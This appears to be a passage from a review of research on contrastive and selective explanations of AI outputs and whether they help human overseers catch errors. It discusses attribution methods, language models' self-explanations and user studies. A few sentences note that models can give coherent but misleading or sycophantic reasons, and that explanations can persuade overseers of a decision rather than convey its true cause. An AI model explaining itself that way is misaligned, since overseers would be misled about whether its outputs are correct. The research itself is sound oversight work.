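Much of this research assumes that people explain by contrast, and a few experiments test that assumption more directly. In a study that Miller reviews, Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon showed people robots from different categories. Some participants described the robots, and others explained why a robot belonged to its category. The describers mentioned more features overall, while the explainers concentrated on the features that distinguished one category from another, although nobody had asked them to compare.

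*How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings* examines how people explain why an object floats, which depends on both the object and the liquid. When participants had nothing to compare the case with, 35.5% gave an explanation based on a contrast and 46.1% cited a property of the object or the liquid, such as its density (some gave more than one kind). When the researchers introduced a contrasting situation, contrast explanations rose to 64.4% and property explanations fell to 18.5%. So a visible contrast has a large effect on how people explain, but without one, nearly two-thirds gave no explicit contrastive explanation. Someone who thinks all explanation is contrastive could reply that these people had an unstated contrast in mind, though that would be hard to test.

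Context and wording also affect how people explain events. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), in *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, tested a pragmatic theory of explanation and found that changing the background to an event changed the style of explanation people gave. Students asked why they chose their university subject tend to talk about the subject, but when asked why their roommate chose a subject, they tend to talk about the roommate. Ann McGill reduced this difference considerably by changing only the question to make the contrast explicit, for example by asking "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?"

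These experiments show that a foil directs attention towards some causes and away from others. They didn't test whether attention goes to the causes that would reveal a mistake.

### How the findings reached AI

This research reached AI mainly through Miller's review. Miller complained that researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to find a better basis for designing them. The review's four main conclusions about everyday explanation are that people ask for contrasts, select a few causes in biased ways, care more about causes than about probabilities, and explain things as part of a social exchange.

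The evidence for these conclusions concerns how people explain things to each other, so applying them to AI is an inference. Miller writes that people "seem to be cognitively wired to process contrastive explanations", and that one can therefore argue that non-experts will find such explanations more intuitive and more valuable. Miller adds that complete explanations are too great a burden, and that a person who names a foil points to the part of the system they don't understand. These arguments are plausible and give good reason to expect contrastive explanations to be easier to follow. But the review's experiments on contrast didn't measure whether people could tell a machine's right answers from its wrong ones.

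The review is also mostly concerned with explanation as a way to build understanding and trust, rather than to detect errors. It suggests that where trust is the aim, persuading someone that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. For an overseer, this would be a defect. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which builds on Miller's work, points out this tension, noting that people rarely explain things to help the listener find flaws in the explainer.

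Some of the preferences Miller describes could even mislead an overseer. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants could explain all of a patient's symptoms with one disease or with a combination of several. They preferred the single disease, and many still did when given figures showing that the combination was more likely. An AI tool that catered to this preference would offer explanations that people accept too easily.

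Miller also defines contrastive explanation more strictly than many who cite the review. A contrastive explanation has to give the difference between fact and foil, which two complete explanations set side by side do not do. The two-sided explanations that Si and colleagues called contrastive therefore don't meet his definition. This doesn't make them less useful, but the psychology of contrast supports them less than the shared name suggests.

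### What explaining does to confidence

People tend to overestimate how well they can explain things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because writing the explanations had exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it to be much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. An overseer who reads an explanation without having to write one doesn't go through the step that exposed those gaps.

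Explaining something can also make people more confident in it. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave participants a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. Participants then judged that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Derek Koehler reviewed this and similar work in 1991 and concluded that explaining why something might be true, or just imagining that it is, generally makes people more confident in it. Koehler argued that the task leads people to adopt the hypothesis temporarily, which affects how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for more.

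Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley found something similar with claims from psychology that were unfamiliar to the public. Miller reports that participants thought a claim more probable after listing either observations that could explain it or observations it could explain. Neither list contained new evidence.

Explaining can also make people worse at handling exceptions, and an AI tool's errors are exceptions when the tool is usually right. In a study by Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder, participants learned to sort examples into categories while either explaining the categories or thinking aloud. Those who explained did better on items that fitted the general pattern and worse on exceptional ones.

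The best-known remedy for this kind of overconfidence is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite results on whether it deters murder. Both sides rated the study they agreed with as the better one, and their views became more extreme. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased made no difference. But the bias disappeared among those who had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

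In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain either one or two possible outcomes of an event. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias towards the first even when the two weren't opposites, apparently because participants went on to think of further outcomes themselves. The bias fell only if the second outcome was plausible.

Asking people for too many alternatives can backfire. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, including how it ended. Some participants then had to list two ways it could have ended differently, and others had to list ten. Listing ten made the actual outcome seem more inevitable. Those participants found the task hard, and seem to have concluded that the war couldn't have gone many other ways. In a second experiment, people who furrowed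 their brows while listing alternatives, which makes a task feel harder, showed the same effect.

These studies measured bias and confidence, so they don't directly show how considering the opposite affects discrimination (d′). It might help an overseer tell right outputs from wrong ones, or it might make them doubt every output a little more.

### Two opposed predictions

The psychology supports two opposite predictions about a contrastive explanation such as the tool's case for "haemorrhage rather than calcification".

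One possible effect is that the foil will prompt the radiologist to look for signs of calcification, which they may not have considered. If the explanation works like the second outcome in Hirt and Markman's experiments, the radiologist may go on to consider other possibilities too. They would then reject more wrong outputs without rejecting many more right ones, so the hit rate would rise more than the false-alarm rate and d′ would increase.

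The opposite prediction is that the explanation will persuade the radiologist, because it gives them both a case for haemorrhage and a reason to dismiss calcification. If reading a case for an answer has the same effect as writing one, the radiologist will become more confident in haemorrhage whether or not it is correct. They would then reject fewer outputs, both right and wrong, so the response bias c would rise, while d′ might not change.

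The "consider the opposite" studies are only indirect evidence for the search prediction. Lord and colleagues had participants imagine the opposite result and reconsider the evidence, and Hirt and Markman had them make a case for the alternative. A contrastive explanation from an AI tool mentions the alternative only to argue against it, and the overseer doesn't have to do anything. The evidence for persuasion is also indirect, because most of the participants whose confidence rose had written the explanations themselves, and reading one may have a weaker effect.

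*The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2020) gives a more direct reason to worry. In its experiment with 340 adults, participants had to find more than one pattern in the data to predict outcomes as well as possible, and those who committed to a single contrast were worse at discovering the other patterns. For example, someone who asks why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake will look for differences between people and may ignore differences between foods.

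The choice of foil probably affects which prediction comes true. A plausible foil gives the overseer something to investigate, while a weak one is easy to dismiss. If the radiologist struggles to think of reasons for a weak foil, Sanna and colleagues' results suggest that the difficulty itself could make the radiologist more confident in the tool's answer. A long list of foils could have the same effect if the overseer had to find reasons for each.

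The two predictions are easiest to tell apart in tasks with at least three possible answers. When the tool is wrong and the foil is right, naming the foil may help simply because it points to the correct answer. When both are wrong, as in the case of the leftover dye, the overseer has to think of another answer. A foil that prompts a broad search should still help, but one that confines attention to haemorrhage and calcification should make the overseer less likely to think of dye than with no explanation.

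## How contrastive and selective explanations of AI outputs are produced

Software can answer "why P rather than Q?" about an AI model's output by calculating an answer from the scores the model gives to P and Q, or by changing the input until the output changes. A language model can also write an answer in ordinary prose. The method affects which of the model's mistakes an overseer could find by reading the explanation.

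### Subtracting one score from the other

A classifier gives every possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. An attribution method splits a score into contributions from the features of the input, such as the words of a text or the regions of an image. Write a_i(P) for the contribution of feature i to the score of P. A non-contrastive explanation lists the features with the largest a_i(P), while a contrastive explanation lists those with the largest difference:

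a_i(P rather than Q) = a_i(P) − a_i(Q)

If the contributions add up to the scores, these differences add up to the gap between P's score and Q's.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, carried out the subtraction inside a neural network. Just before its final step, the network represents the input as a vector h, a long list of numbers. The score of P is w_P · h, where w_P is the set of weights for P, so the gap is

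s(P) − s(Q) = (w_P − w_Q) · h

Only the part of h along the direction w_P − w_Q affects the gap, so the method discards the rest. To find which features matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and measured the change in P's share of the probability, p(P)/(p(P) + p(Q)).

One test of this method used a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Removing information about gender had by far its largest effect on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney" (0.804 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.225 for the next pair, "professor" rather than "teacher"). In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. Naming the foil showed which choices relied on gender.

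### The error that both answers share

The subtraction can also hide a mistake. In this invented example, the tool from the earlier sections outputs "haemorrhage" (P), and the foil is "calcification" (Q).

| Feature | Contribution to P | Contribution to Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the patch | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Swelling around it | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shape of its edge | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
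| Total | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

Brightness is the strongest feature, so a non-contrastive explanation would put it first. The contrastive explanation leaves it out and cites the swelling instead.

Now suppose the patch isn't real and appeared only because the patient moved during the scan. A third answer, "artefact", has a score of 2 that doesn't depend on brightness. If the tool had read the brightness correctly, brightness would have added nothing to the scores of P and Q. Those scores would have been 1.5 and 1.1, and "artefact" would have won. The misread brightness caused the error, but the explanation omits it.

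The same thing can happen when the foil is the right answer. For example, the patch may be brighter than the tool registered, and the true value would have contributed 3 to haemorrhage and 4 to calcification. Calcification would then have won by 5.1 to 4.5. A difference of 0 means only that the brightness the tool registered contributed equally to both answers.

Contrastive explanations leave out anything that supports both answers equally, and researchers usually count this as an advantage. Jacovi and colleagues point out that such information is irrelevant to the contrast. This is true as long as the model has read the input correctly, but overseers are needed partly because the model may have misread it.

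One remedy is to report the shared features separately. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines explanations with three parts: what supports the fact, what would have supported the foil, and the context common to both. In its example, a program classifies a large white bird as a pelican rather than a seagull. The explanation cites the bird's size and the pouch under its beak as the differences, and lists the white body and webbed feet as shared context. However, under another definition in the paper, which selects the shortest reasons, the explanation for the same bird has no shared context. The method also requires a classifier written as logical formulas, and the explanations become hard to compute as the formulas grow.

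### Attribution in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from tens of thousands. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argued that having so many options makes a foil especially useful. When GPT-2, a model from 2019, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary attribution tends to highlight "from", which explains little more than why the next word ends in "-ing". With "crying" as the foil, the explanation highlights "dog", and with "walking" it highlights "stop".

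They tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. GPT-2's choice was wrong half the time. The "erasure" method in the table removes each word in turn and records how the scores change, while "gradient × input" estimates this effect without removing any words.

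| Explanation | All cases | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input, non-contrastive | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| Erasure, non-contrastive | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions did significantly better overall. The advantage is only about 1.5 percentage points, and with some 800 guesses per row, sampling error alone could produce a gap that size. When GPT-2 was wrong, the contrastive versions raised participants' accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points, but only to about chance. Participants were also predicting the model's choice rather than judging whether it was correct.

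Later work has shown that attribution scores depend heavily on the exact question being asked. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues "Le chien est" with "noir". The French words already written help to predict "noir", but its meaning comes from the word "black" in the prompt. A high score for the French words therefore doesn't show which part of the prompt mattered. Conversely, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that methods linking each output token straight to the prompt miss influence that passes through the model's own earlier text. Tracing those indirect paths made attributions more faithful to the model, by up to 40% on average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists more basic open questions, including whether to explain one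 token or a whole answer, and whether a "feature" should be a token, a sentence or a document.

The closest successor to Yin and Neubig's work is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, by Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They collected 926 failures by small open models (up to 4 billion parameters) on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the model towards a correct answer. They then attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the words of the input.

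In one case, a user had forbidden commas and the smallest model wrote one anyway. The attribution showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against writing one, whereas in a larger model it clearly did. Outside mathematics, the highlighted input explained most of the failures studied. Many mathematical failures remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the model's layers. For instance, when a model writes a wrong digit after calculating a power, a list of influential input words doesn't show the error in the calculation.

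Only about a fifth of the failures yielded a usable pair of tokens, partly because the researchers required the alternative to lead to a correct answer. More importantly, they had to know the correct answer to choose the foil. This method suits a developer investigating a known failure, but an overseer who could supply this foil would already have caught the error.

### How much difference the foil makes

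Contrastive and non-contrastive attributions are often similar. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared them in three families of language model (RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) trained as classifiers. When there were two possible answers, the correlation between the two kinds of attribution was above 0.99, presumably because evidence for one answer is also evidence against the other. When the models chose among five medical professions, the correlation was around 0.9 for RoBERTa and 0.75 for GPT-2, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5.

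Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that showed why someone was, say, a nurse, or a nurse rather than a physician. People marked about eight words without a foil and four with one, but broadly agreed on which words mattered. Their choices matched the models' contrastive attributions no better than they matched the non-contrastive ones. The researchers conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default. However, the participants were justifying a label they had been given, and professions as different as dentist and psychologist may not need much contrast.

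In the same study, the more certain a model was of its answer, the more similar its contrastive and non-contrastive attributions were. If this also holds when the model is wrong, naming a foil will add least to the explanations of confident errors, which is a problem for oversight.

### Changing the input

A different approach is to find what would have changed the output. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method based on what doctors call pertinent positives and negatives. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia. The absence of phlegm and chills points to flu, so these missing symptoms are pertinent negatives.

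For an image, the software finds a small set of existing pixels that is enough to produce the same output (the pertinent positive). It then finds the smallest addition to the blank areas that would change the output (the pertinent negative). For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative might be a short line at the top that would turn it into a 5. The search penalises large changes and, where possible, changes that make the image look unnatural.

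This is one way to handle the problem of the many absences, since only those that separate the case from its nearest alternative count. An overseer can also check the cited absences against the case. If the explanation cites the absence of chills but the patient is shivering, the tool has missed a symptom.

For language models, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, search over changed prompts. Their software hides parts of the prompt, fills the gaps with other words, runs the new prompts through the model and scores the responses. It looks for the x that will

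minimise f(x₀, x) subject to g(x₀, y₀, y) ≥ δ

Here x₀ and y₀ are the original prompt and response, x is the edited prompt, y is the response to x, f counts the edits and g measures how different the responses are. The user chooses g, which might measure whether y contradicts y₀ or is less helpful than y₀. The threshold δ sets how large the difference must be. CELL, the main version of the method, also limits the number of calls to the model, which matters for long documents.

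In one example, changing "right-wing conservatism" to "conservatism" reversed the model's answer. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the change in output is real because the software runs the new prompt. CELL found a contradictory response for 58% to 79% of prompts, depending on the model and the size of the pieces it replaced. A language model judged the quality of the edits, so the experiments don't show whether the edits help people. An overseer could reasonably distrust an answer that flips after a trivial change of wording, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

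### Choosing the foil

All contrastive methods depend on a choice of foil. The easiest foil to obtain is the model's runner-up, the answer with the second-highest score. The runner-up may be the right answer, but if the model has misread something that supports both of its top answers, as in the brightness example, the right answer may be much further down the list. In a language model, the runner-up may also be just a rewording of the top answer.

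Alternatively, the overseer can answer first, and the tool can use that answer as the foil. The explanation then shows which features caused an actual disagreement. But if the overseer was right, the explanation gives reasons against the correct answer. And if they made the same mistake as the tool, there is no disagreement to explain.

A system can also use a model of human answers to predict what a person would answer, as Buçinca and colleagues do. The overseer then doesn't have to answer first, and the explanation can address a common misconception. This is less useful for someone who doesn't share the misconception. It also can't expose a mistake that the tool and most people share, because the predicted answer then matches the tool's.

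Jacovi and colleagues reverse the process by starting with a suspect feature, such as gender, and looking for the foil against which that feature matters most. This can help an auditor who knows what to suspect, but it doesn't show whether a particular output is wrong.

### Selecting what people consider relevant

Contrast is one way to shorten an explanation. Lai and colleagues propose another, which is to select features according to what the recipient needs, and they describe three possible goals. Selecting for relevance means favouring features the recipient considers important to the task, such as the words that matter for judging whether a film review is positive. Selecting for abnormality means favouring features that would surprise the recipient, which suits an engineer looking for faults. Selecting for changeability means favouring features the recipient can do something about, such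 as how often a rejected loan applicant asks for credit.

The system first needs data on what people consider relevant, abnormal or changeable. This data can come from the recipient, a panel of similar people or domain experts, who either pick features from a few examples or criticise the features that the AI's explanation highlights. A second model then predicts their preferences for new cases.

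Lai and colleagues tested the relevance goal with an AI that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was correct about 85% of the time. The original explanations highlighted the ten words that most influenced the AI's judgment. The selective versions greyed out, but did not remove, any of these words that people were unlikely to consider relevant. Each participant judged 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them.

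In the first experiment, 118 people saw either the original explanations or selective ones based on their own input. The selective explanations had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance. Those who had picked words themselves did slightly worse, perhaps because they had supplied only about 11 different words each, mostly positive. Those who had criticised the AI's explanations approved about 52. Both groups felt they understood the AI better but found the study more mentally demanding.

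The second experiment, with 161 people, used the majority view of the earlier critics, so participants had no extra work. When the reviews were a random sample, selective explanations cut overreliance from 44.4% to 31.5% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 81.8%. These figures imply that underreliance also fell slightly, from 6.4% to 4.9%. Participants didn't just become more suspicious, because their ability to tell correct AI outputs from incorrect ones (d′) rose from about 1.7 to 2.1.

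The improvement didn't appear in two other groups, who judged the same 20 reviews used in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues attribute this to that set of reviews, because the mistakes in the first experiment were concentrated on two of them. But this also means the benefit depends on which cases people judge, and the positive result comes from two groups of about 40 people.

The improvement came from adding the judgment of people who know how film reviews work. When the AI was wrong, selection raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. Selection might not help in a task where the people providing the input know little.

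Selecting features for relevance could do harm if the software removed the other features instead of greying them out. Suppose a tool has labelled a patch "haemorrhage" because of a mark left by one particular scanner. A radiologist would consider the mark irrelevant to the diagnosis, so the software could remove it, even though it is the best evidence that the tool has gone wrong. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this tension between selecting features and showing how the model works, and suggest keeping the original explanation visible where showing how the model works matters most.

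### When the model writes its own explanation

A language model can answer "why P rather than Q?" directly, without any attribution or search. The answer may be well written and still not describe how the model reached P. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) distinguishes three properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model outputs "haemorrhage" and explains that a patch on the scan has a low density. The explanation is faithful if the low density really led to the output, truthful if the density really is low, and plausible if it convinces the radiologist. An explanation can have any of these properties without the others.

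*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that written explanations are faithful. A model generates them the same way it generates any other text, with no access to information about how it made its prediction. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the explanation may not apply to the answer the model would otherwise have given. Finally, models can produce coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, hallucination or sycophancy.

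Faithfulness is also hard to test. A common method is to change the input and check whether the answer and the explanation change together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports the objection that this measures only whether a model is consistent with itself. The answer and the explanation could still come from different internal computations.

Counterfactual explanations are easier to check, because one can make the proposed change and see whether the prediction changes. A model might say that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when asked for such changes, leading models nearly always gave ones that altered their prediction. But the changes were larger than necessary, and there was a trade-off between keeping them small and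 altering the prediction. An overseer learns little from a large change, since almost any patient would be at low risk if all their readings were normal. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had more encouraging results: larger models were much better at finding edits that changed their own predictions (a correlation of 0.87), and most of the edits were small.

There is also good evidence that written explanations contain information about a model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models tried to predict how a model would respond to an input, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Very weak models gave less faithful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were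 not clearly more faithful. This evidence is about predicting what a model will do, not judging whether it is right.

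## Explanations that defend the AI's answer against a rival

Buçinca and colleagues ran the most direct test of strictly contrastive explanations. Their explanations argued for an AI's answer over the one people likely had in mind. People learned more about the task from these explanations than from non-contrastive ones, but they accepted just as many wrong answers.

### Building a contrast around a common mistake

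The task was to pick the best exercise for a fictional person from seven options: aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. One of them, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who exercises little. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The screen shows the AI's suggestion, pilates, along with a statement that many people would choose resistance training.

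The non-contrastive explanation lists everything in favour of pilates. Its intensity suits Natalie, it builds both muscle and flexibility, and people usually do it indoors and in groups. The contrastive explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

The software has four parts. The first is a task model, which chooses the fact (pilates). It gives each exercise y a score for each person x:

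f(x, y) = w · g(x, y)

Here g measures how well the exercise fits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and w is a list of weights for these considerations. The researchers estimated the expert weights, w_e, from a kinesiology (human movement) specialist's 322 comparisons between exercises.

The second part, a model of lay answers, determines the foil (resistance training). It uses the same formula with different weights, which the researchers estimated from 100 choices by 20 non-experts. The foil is the exercise with the highest lay score, other than the AI's suggestion. This foil matched the task model's runner-up only 63% of the time, so modelling lay answers often changed the comparison.

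The third part, the contrast module, subtracts one exercise's weighted merits from the other's:

Δ = w_e ∘ g(x, fact) − w_e ∘ g(x, foil)

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication of the two lists, so Δ has a separate number for each consideration. Positive numbers are advantages of the fact, and negative numbers are advantages of the foil. Contrastive attribution uses the same subtraction, but on words or pixels instead of ideas such as flexibility.

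Finally, a language model (GPT-4) turns the result into prose and adds linking facts, such as that pilates lengthens muscles. It has little room to invent reasons because the other parts supply the two exercises and the differences between them. One of the researchers checked the explanations and found only occasional confusion about whether a person preferred to be indoors or outdoors.

### What people learned and what they accepted

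Each of the experiment's 628 participants answered five questions without AI, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more without AI. The simulated AI answered ten of the 14 questions correctly (71.4%). In earlier trials, people working alone were right about 30% of the time.

One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's suggestion with a non-contrastive explanation. A third group saw a contrast with the predicted foil, and a fourth saw a contrast with a random foil. The last group answered first and then saw a contrast with their own answer.

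| Group | Later score without AI | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| Non-contrastive | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Contrastive, random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Contrastive, own answer as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The later scores account for how well people did on the first five questions. The predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the non-contrastive explanation, but the gap of 0.08 is less than half a question out of five. Its advantage over a random foil was only marginally significant. People high in actively open-minded thinking learned more from the predicted foil than others did.

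The lead over the group without AI may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but they applied this rule only to the groups that had AI.

No two explanation groups differed significantly in overreliance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the predicted foil, compared with the non-contrastive explanation, ran from a reduction of 0.22 standard deviations to an increase of 0.27, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Accuracy with the AI's help was also similar, at 0.56 with the predicted foil and 0.58 with the non-contrastive explanation.

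Across all the groups with AI, people's average accuracy was 0.56 overall and 0.14 when the AI was wrong. This implies that they accepted about 73% of its right answers and nearly 60% of its wrong ones, so their ability to tell them apart (d′) was only about 0.4.

People rejected a little over 40% of the wrong suggestions, but about two-thirds of these rejections replaced one wrong exercise with another. On the same questions, people without AI were right 29% of the time, about twice as often as people with it.

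### Why the contrast may have failed

To make the AI err, the researchers replaced its suggestion with the mistake lay people were most likely to make. The predicted foil was then the second most likely mistake. On these questions, the explanation therefore supported a common misconception, although it was meant to correct one.

For Natalie, an error of this kind might be "resistance training rather than swimming, because it builds more muscle". The reason is true, but the answer is wrong, and the explanation doesn't mention pilates. It also doesn't show why the AI made the error, because the lay model produced the suggestion while the contrast module compared the two exercises using the expert's weights. A participant could find the mistake only by knowing enough about exercise to think of pilates.

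Buçinca and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. The first is that the second suggestion was even worse than the original one, so people who compared them may have settled for the better of two wrong answers. Earlier experiments had found that a second suggestion can reduce overreliance, perhaps by reminding people that there are alternatives.

Another result from the study supports this interpretation. When people rejected the AI's suggestion, they were more likely to choose the foil if the screen had named it, even though the explanation argued against it. They chose a random foil about as often as a predicted one. Naming an answer seems to make people consider it, which could help if the answer is right, but the predicted foil was wrong on all 14 questions.

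A direct test would vary the foil on questions where the AI is wrong. Some participants would see the right answer as the foil, others a plausible wrong answer, and others an implausible one. Another group would see only the foil, with no argument against it, to separate the effect of being reminded of an alternative from the effect of the argument. If the first explanation is correct, overreliance should fall mainly when the foil is the right answer.

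The test would also need questions where the AI is right and the foil is a tempting mistake. Otherwise, people could do well by choosing the foil every time, with no gain in d′.

Even a positive result would have limited practical value unless the foil is often right when the AI is wrong. This is possible if lay people and the AI make different mistakes. The lay model agreed with the expert model on 60% of 50 new cases, although the individuals it learned from were right only 30% of the time. However, the experiment was designed so that the AI's errors were ones lay people make.

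The second proposed reason is that people find a contrast with their own answer persuasive. Earlier studies found that people rely less on wrong advice if they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Yet the group that answered first had an overreliance rate of 0.59. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that telling people why their answer was inferior cancelled the benefit of answering first.

The experiment can't establish this, because no group answered first and then saw only non-contrastive explanations. Also, when someone's first answer matched the AI's suggestion, the software gave a non-contrastive explanation instead of a contrastive one. This probably happened often when the AI was wrong, because its wrong suggestions were mistakes people commonly make. The figure of 0.59 therefore combines people the AI persuaded to change their answer with people who had already made the same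 mistake.

Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may do little to stop a written explanation from misleading people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. When people without AI experience had chosen correctly and the AI disagreed, text explanations led them to switch to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time. Bar charts misled people with AI experience most often, 59.0% of the time.

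To test whether the contrast itself persuades people, researchers should have every participant answer first, then randomly assign each one to see the AI's answer alone, a non-contrastive explanation, a contrast with their own answer, or a contrast with some other answer. The important cases are those where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. An explanation that only persuades would make people abandon right answers as well as wrong ones.

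Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrastive explanations when the AI is confident in its answer. This could reduce the number of wrong answers that come with a persuasive argument, but the AI would be confident in those that remain, and an overseer may find them especially hard to question.

### Shorter explanations and higher trust

A study of a different kind of AI offers some evidence about whether contrastive explanations make people more trusting. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that choose actions using explicit goals and beliefs about the world. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends a method that explains such an agent's actions by listing its relevant goals, beliefs and preferences.

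In one example, an agent fetches its staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six items:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann, a colleague with a coffee machine, isn't in her office.
- It prefers using its own card to borrowing one.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop.

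If the question is "why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?", only two items remain: it has its own card, and it prefers that card to a borrowed one.

Winikoff tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated sets of goals and plans. Once the full explanations had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length even as the full ones grew. This is an advantage for an overseer with little time, provided that the omitted items are correct.

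The human study compared full explanations, contrastive explanations and no explanation. It analysed 104 people's responses to six scenarios, three about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full explanations. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone.

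Other results were weaker. People with contrastive explanations felt they understood the system better in only one scenario, which could easily be chance given six separate tests. In two scenarios, they were more confident that the system had acted correctly. They didn't rate the contrastive explanations as significantly better than the full ones.

When participants also compared the two kinds of explanation directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. One scenario shows why the foil matters. The robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation is just that it has a spatula. This answers "why not flip it by throwing it?", but someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first side was ready.

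Winikoff counts higher trust as a benefit because the systems were trustworthy. To test error detection, the study would also have needed cases where the robot or drone did something wrong.

Contrastive explanations also did not significantly raise trust compared with no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw none. Winikoff suggests that explanations may reduce trust when they are too long or complex. The advantage of contrastive explanations over full ones may therefore have come partly from avoiding this effect.

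A long explanation can also reduce trust for a good reason, by showing the reader an error. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation says that its task is to guide a first responder. This is probably a wording error in the survey, but if a real drone had confused its tasks, the full explanation would have given an overseer a chance to notice, whereas the contrastive versions leave out the task.

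### Whether learning could help later

The learning result in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests that contrastive explanations could also help gradually, by teaching overseers the task. An overseer who understands the task better may need less help to recognise a wrong answer. Participants who saw contrasts with their own answers also gave somewhat better first answers as the 14 questions went on, so some of the learning happened while they were using the AI.

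But the final test had no AI, so it measured whether people could find the right exercise, not whether they would reject a wrong suggestion. People who can do the first may still fail to do the second. On the main-task questions that the AI got wrong, people with AI did much worse than people without it, which suggests that many failed to use knowledge they already had.

Evidence from people with relevant experience is mixed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5%. The two groups' error rates did not differ significantly when the AI's only explanation was written reasoning. Both groups did about equally well on these questions without AI, so knowing more of the answers can't alone explain why tutors were better at resisting wrong labels.

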